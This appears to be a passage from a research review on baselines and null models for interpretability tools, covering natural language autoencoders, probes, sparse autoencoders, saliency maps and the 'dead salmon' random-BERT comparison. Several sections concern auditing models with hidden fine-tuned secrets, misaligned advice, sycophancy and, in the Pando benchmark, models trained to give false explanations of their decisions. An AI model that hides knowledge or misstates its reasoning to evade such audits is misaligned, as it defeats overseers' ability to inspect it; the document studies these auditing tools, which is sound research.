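Testing several fine-tuned targets on the same prompt avoids many of these problems. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied Anthropic's released verbalizers to Taboo models with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". Within each model family, the prompt and verbalizer stayed the same and only the target's weights changed. At tokens in the prompt, the NLA named the target's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another target's word at most 2.8% of the time. Neither text inversion nor a fixed habit of the verbalizer can explain this difference.

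Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer the difference between two models' activations:

Δ(x) = h_fine-tuned(x) − h_original(x)

The text x is the same for both models, so the subtraction removes whatever they represent identically. In tests with 20 secret words on each of four models, the NLA recovered most of the words, often from tokens before the user's message, where the only text was a standard system prompt and formatting. It mentioned "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" for every target, so its success on those words could come from a general tendency to produce them. The other words appeared mainly for the right target.

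They then trained the verbalizer further on some of the secret words and tested it on others. For Qwen2.5-7B, correct mentions rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on the new words, while mentions of other targets' words mostly stayed below 2%. The improvement was much smaller for Gemma-3-12B.

NLAs were less successful at identifying broader changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared methods on three models that had learned to give risky financial, bad medical or dangerous sports advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the NLA averaged 2.67 and an activation oracle 3.18. An older method that needs no training scored 3.55, and an agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions often began with the style of the text and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, which misled the agent that interpreted them.

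### Behaviour that nobody planted

Secret words are relatively easy to notice because nothing in the prompt explains them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that, in its framework, only such fine-tuned secrets allow a monitor with access to activations to outperform one that reads the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour that researchers had not deliberately trained into a model in *Would this change your answer?*. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

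Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts of such behaviour and predicted whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change it. The researchers compared its predictions from the transcript alone with those it made with the help of an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the results on either target. They changed some predictions, but the helpful and misleading changes offset each other. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but very rarely stated that one caused the other.

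This result also raises doubts about some of the NLA paper's case studies. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. These descriptions led Anthropic to find training examples in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone, and could do the same for the paper's three other case studies. An NLA might still help an auditor choose between several reasonable guesses, but the prediction experiment showed no such benefit.

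Whether an NLA adds anything can depend on how capable a model it is compared with. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was almost always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone. The NLA may have revealed something that Qwen represented but could not report, or the verbalizer may have made some of the inferences itself. In either case, a more capable model could get the information from the document alone.

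## Which comparison tests what, and which should be standard

Researchers test these tools by removing something and checking whether the score drops. They might remove a probe's labels, a transformer's trained weights, half of an autoencoder, or a verbalizer's access to activations. An unchanged score supports a different conclusion in each case.

| Randomised or withheld | Example | A match rules out the claim that … | It leaves open … |
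|---|---|---|---|
| A probe's labels, with one fixed random label per word | Control tasks for part-of-speech probes | high accuracy requires meaningful labels | whether the probe memorised the real labels too |
| The labels in the target model's own training | Saliency maps after training on shuffled labels | the map shows how images relate to their true labels | whether it shows features the network learned while memorising |
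| Input embeddings, with a new random vector each time a token occurs | The control version of Pythia | the score depends on which tokens the model receives | what produced the score |
| All weights | Pythia's original random weights | the score alone is evidence of learning | whether the model learned something the score misses |
| All weights except the embeddings | Pythia with random layers and trained embeddings | the score alone is evidence of learning in the layers | how much the embeddings learned |
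| Part of the tool | Autoencoders with random decoders | a good score requires training that part | whether the target model matters |
| Access to activations | Text-only baselines for verbalizers | success requires the model's internals | whether the tool used them anyway |

Keeping the trained embeddings when randomizing the layers can change the conclusion. Training tends to give related tokens similar vectors, so this model still contains much of what it learned from text. If a probe does as well on it as on the fully trained model, the score is no evidence that the layers learned anything, though the embeddings may have learned a lot.

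People can also read too much into a gap between the scores. Heap and colleagues, for example, suspected that part of the gap they found came from the scale of the weights.

### Tests that use only half of a tool

Researchers who randomise part of a tool need to know whether the test uses that part. Chanin damaged a public sparse autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in two ways. One version kept each latent's encoder vector but shuffled the decoder vectors, so a latent active on French text might now add the direction for legal language. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept about as many latents active as before.

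| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or auto-interpretability, which use only the latents' activations, but the score for causal editing collapsed.

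The autoencoder with random weights did worse on every test, but it still scored 0.744 on probing. If guessing scores 0.5, its lead over guessing was about two-thirds of the original's. Chanin warns that a casual reader might think such a result came from a weak but meaningful autoencoder. Chanin also counts targeted probe perturbation among the tests that detect both kinds of damage, but this seems generous, since the original's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

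### The dead salmon and the random BERT

The best-known null model comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner measures a signal in each of many small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each voxel for a change in signal while a photograph is on the screen.

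At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels passed, and several formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels also have similar signals, partly because the software smooths the images, so false positives tend to cluster. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

*Go Figure*, a paper about images in neuroscience, points out that the salmon study was meant to show only that researchers who run thousands of tests should correct for them. People often cite the study instead as evidence that brain scans are unreliable. Its famous picture may have encouraged this misreading, because it shows only the result before correction.

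*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and found the directions in which these averages varied most. Several directions correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

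The paper deliberately left out any correction for multiple tests, and says the correlations would probably not survive one. The probe's accuracy would survive, because it isn't a fluke. Unlike the dead salmon, which can't see the photographs, a BERT with random weights does receive the sentences, and words such as "awful" change its activations in a consistent way. A probe can learn this pattern and use it on new reviews, so its accuracy doesn't show that BERT has learned about sentiment.

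### Four kinds of failure

The paper treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a researcher swapped a certain activation. Its error is

L(e) = the average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far the two answers differ. For example, if every question is about a swap between two inputs, and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, then L is one minus interchange-intervention accuracy. The paper uses this definition to separate four failures.

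| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, the data or the settings, or is a fluke among many tests | The salmon's active voxels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind has a high error | A linear map for a variable that the network stores non-linearly |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations have equally low errors | The 85 circuits for XOR in one small network |
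| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Treating a probe's accuracy as proof that the network uses a property |

Comparisons with null models mainly help with the last of these. They do little about non-identifiability, because a trained network can clearly outperform every random one and still allow many explanations. The paper suggests asking about a wider range of interventions or allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Asking fewer questions can't help, because any explanation that answers the full set perfectly also answers every subset of it.

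The paper argues that non-identifiability is the common cause of the field's problems. This fits circuits and alignment maps well, but saliency maps less well. Guided backpropagation gives only one map for each network, image and class. Its main fault is that the map hardly depends on the class it should explain, so the measurement doesn't match the claim.

### Testing a result against random networks

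To test a result, the paper applies the same tool to B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, a trained network ranked with B random ones would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1), so p can't be smaller than this. The smallest possible p is about 0.048 (1/21) with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 (1/101) with 100.

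Suppose a probe predicts whether a review is positive with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of probe scores between 73% and 79% on 20 random networks, with an average of 76%. No random network reaches 80%, so p = 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But 26 of the 30 points above guessing are available without training the network, and only the other 4 are evidence of learning. If one random network had scored 81%, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result would not pass the threshold.

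*The Dead Salmons* applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer differed significantly from random networks |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers scored significantly higher |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | The final layers scored significantly higher |

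In the first two tasks, the random networks had no trained weights. In the third task, they kept Pythia's trained embeddings, and only the layers above were randomised. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

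An improvement of many standard deviations can still be small, because the standard deviation here measures how much the random networks differ from one another. If they are all nearly the same, the standard deviation is tiny. Researchers should therefore report the difference in the original units as well as its significance.

The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The experiment used 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over all tokens, so more data or another way of combining tokens might have revealed a difference. The trained network's advantage also grew in later layers. The paper similarly notes that the other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but that much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

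Testing many layers raises the chance of a false positive, as in the salmon study. BERT has 12 layers, and the strictest common correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0042. A p-value that low requires at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer. This replaces twelve tests with one, so 20 random networks are enough to reach significance.

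### Which checks suit which tools

| Tool | Most useful checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Random weights in every layer, with more than one similarity measure | New maps for each random network |
| Probes | Random weights, control labels and a text-only classifier | New probes, and activations from each random network |
| Sparse autoencoders | Random weights and partly random autoencoders | A new autoencoder for each baseline |
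| Alignment maps | Random weights, new inputs and deliberately false hypotheses | A new map for each baseline |
| Verbalizers | A text-only model, and targets with knowledge the verbalizer lacks | Fine-tuning the targets |

*The Dead Salmons* argues that such checks need not take much computation, even on large models. Random networks need no training, and some null models require no more than a single pass through the network. This is true for probes and most saliency maps, but much less so for sparse autoencoders, because a new one must be trained for each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train an autoencoder for one layer of a fairly small model. At that rate, 20 random networks would take about 240 hours. It would be more realistic to use a few random networks and report the size of the gap between them and the trained network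 instead of a p-value.

Korznikov and colleagues also propose a four-step protocol for anyone who uses standard scores to argue that a new autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

1. Train the new autoencoder and their three baselines (frozen decoder, soft-frozen decoder and frozen encoder) with the same data and settings.
2. Evaluate all four with every measure that supports the argument.
3. Repeat with several random seeds if possible.
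4. Consider the gap on each measure separately, without combining them into a single pass or fail.

One seed would take about 48 hours on the same hardware, and three would take about 144. The last step matters because each baseline restricts a different part of the autoencoder. The protocol could also apply to related tools such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, but Korznikov and colleagues have not tried this. The protocol doesn't replace a comparison with a random model.

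Training a probe on shuffled labels takes very little compute, because researchers can reuse stored activations. The same test for saliency maps requires retraining the target model on shuffled labels, which is easy for a small image classifier but infeasible for a large language model.

Input-only baselines are the easiest check to run on the largest models because they don't require access to the model's weights, but they are also the easiest to make too weak. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, and the oracle gave better answers than Qwen did after reading the full text. But Qwen had no special training for the task, unlike the text-only copy that roughly matched the oracle on their benchmark.

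A tool can also score poorly for reasons that have nothing to do with the activations. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its AUC, which uses the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No", was 0.83. In the backtracking test, the oracle's average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation to 2.10 with the last 50. A fair comparison needs a well-trained baseline and a tool with suitable settings.

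The most informative check for a verbalizer is to run it on a target model that has learned facts the verbalizer hasn't, or preferably on several targets that have each learned different facts. Someone has to fine-tune these targets and confirm that they learned the facts. The developers of a large model can do this, but outsiders usually can't because they don't have access to its activations. The same restriction applies to every check that changes the weights.

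It is risky for outsiders to run the checks on a smaller open model and assume that the results carry over to larger ones. Heap and colleagues found that on Pythia-70M, autoencoders trained on random models had relatively low auto-interpretability scores, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed at larger sizes. Someone who tested only the smallest model might have concluded that a high score was a good sign of learning.

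Some null models for large networks take less compute, but they test narrower claims. Randomising one block can show whether a finding depends on that block. Randomly rotating the activations at one layer can test a claim about individual neurons, since each new coordinate mixes many of the old ones. Rotation can't test most linear probes, because the probe can learn the rotated direction just as easily.

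### Objections

Heap and colleagues accept the objection that a random network still preserves information about its input, so a tool's findings about it may be correct. Whether similar results on the trained and random networks are a problem depends on the claim. A layer can contain information about parts of speech in both networks, but the claim that the model learned to represent parts of speech needs evidence that the trained network contains more than the random one.

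The choice of null model can also decide the result in advance. White noise is easy to beat, so beating it proves little. A network with random upper layers and trained lower ones can be too strict, because a faithful saliency map may rightly change little when only the upper layers are randomized. Random layers on top of trained embeddings are too strict for testing whether the model learned something, but they are the right comparison for a claim about its layers. Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by first stating what they claim is necessary and then removing only that.

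Equal average scores can hide large differences, as they did with the latents from trained and random Pythia models. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Such hidden differences are a good reason to report the spread of scores and a second measure, such as token entropy, but the average still isn't evidence of learning.

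*The Dead Salmons* itself exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which seems right. For instance, a natural language autoencoder led Anthropic to the training examples that explained Claude's unexpected Russian answers. Those examples are evidence whether or not the autoencoder would pass a null test. The exemption no longer applies when a paper presents the tool's description as a finding about the model.

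The most practical objection is that users may care only about whether a tool helps them, and so have little reason to worry about its score on a random network. But judging whether a tool is useful also requires a comparison, because a simpler method might help just as much. Bauer and colleagues say that in many settings, though not all, people can get the same insight by reading a model's written reasoning. They also found that oracles with extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. The objection therefore makes random-weight tests less important for some users, but it makes comparisons with input-only baselines and simpler tools more important.

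### How far the checks have spread

As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed missing baselines among the main problems in evaluating interpretability methods. They wrote that researchers often don't adequately compare new methods with random activations, individual neurons or methods that only observe behaviour.

Saliency research has gone furthest, but its tests vary greatly in how much they can reveal. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains how a vision transformer recognises birds and aircraft from their parts. The researchers randomised the model's class prototypes, the vectors it compares images with, and later also its fine-tuned blocks. The rank correlation with the original explanations fell from 1 to about 0, while accuracy on birds fell from 92.0% to 1.5%. The method passed, but random prototypes were bound to change the explanation, because its terms add up almost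 exactly to the class score.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) has a better design. It uses integrated gradients to explain a weather model and compares the resulting maps with maps from five copies of the model with random weights. It also compares the random copies' maps with one another, which shows how similar two maps can be when the networks share only an architecture and an input. The trained model's maps were less similar to the random ones than the random ones were to each other, so the difference can't come just from the usual variation between random networks.

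Even "full" randomisation can leave trained weights in place. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the cascading randomisation of a vision transformer kept the trained query, key and value weights, which determine what each attention module looks for and passes on. These make up about a quarter of the weights in a standard transformer block. The researchers state this, and leave out SSIM because Binder and colleagues criticised it for rewarding noise. Readers need such details to interpret a high similarity score.

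*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to study a transformer that models the course of patients' diseases, and compares the autoencoder with several alternatives, including random directions. The random directions left 67% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the autoencoder, but they beat the autoencoder on some measures of how strongly each latent favoured particular contexts. The paper bases its case for the autoencoder on a combination of measures.

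New benchmarks have begun to include baselines in the score. *Pando* (2026) trains models to make decisions that follow a known decision tree. Some of these models also learn to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give false explanations, and some to give none. A tool's score is how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour over methods that only question the model, so it gets no credit for finding what good questioning would reveal.

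Neuroscience shows that making a check easy isn't enough to make it standard. When Bennett and colleagues surveyed articles from 2008, every major software package for brain scans already included corrections for multiple tests, but only 74% of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* used one. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 posters did.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims that a small circuit carries out a task, and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains explicit evidence for each item. Reviewers could use the tool to spot a missing baseline in seconds. But because it checks only the written explanation, it might miss that a baseline was too weak or that "random" weights were partly trained.
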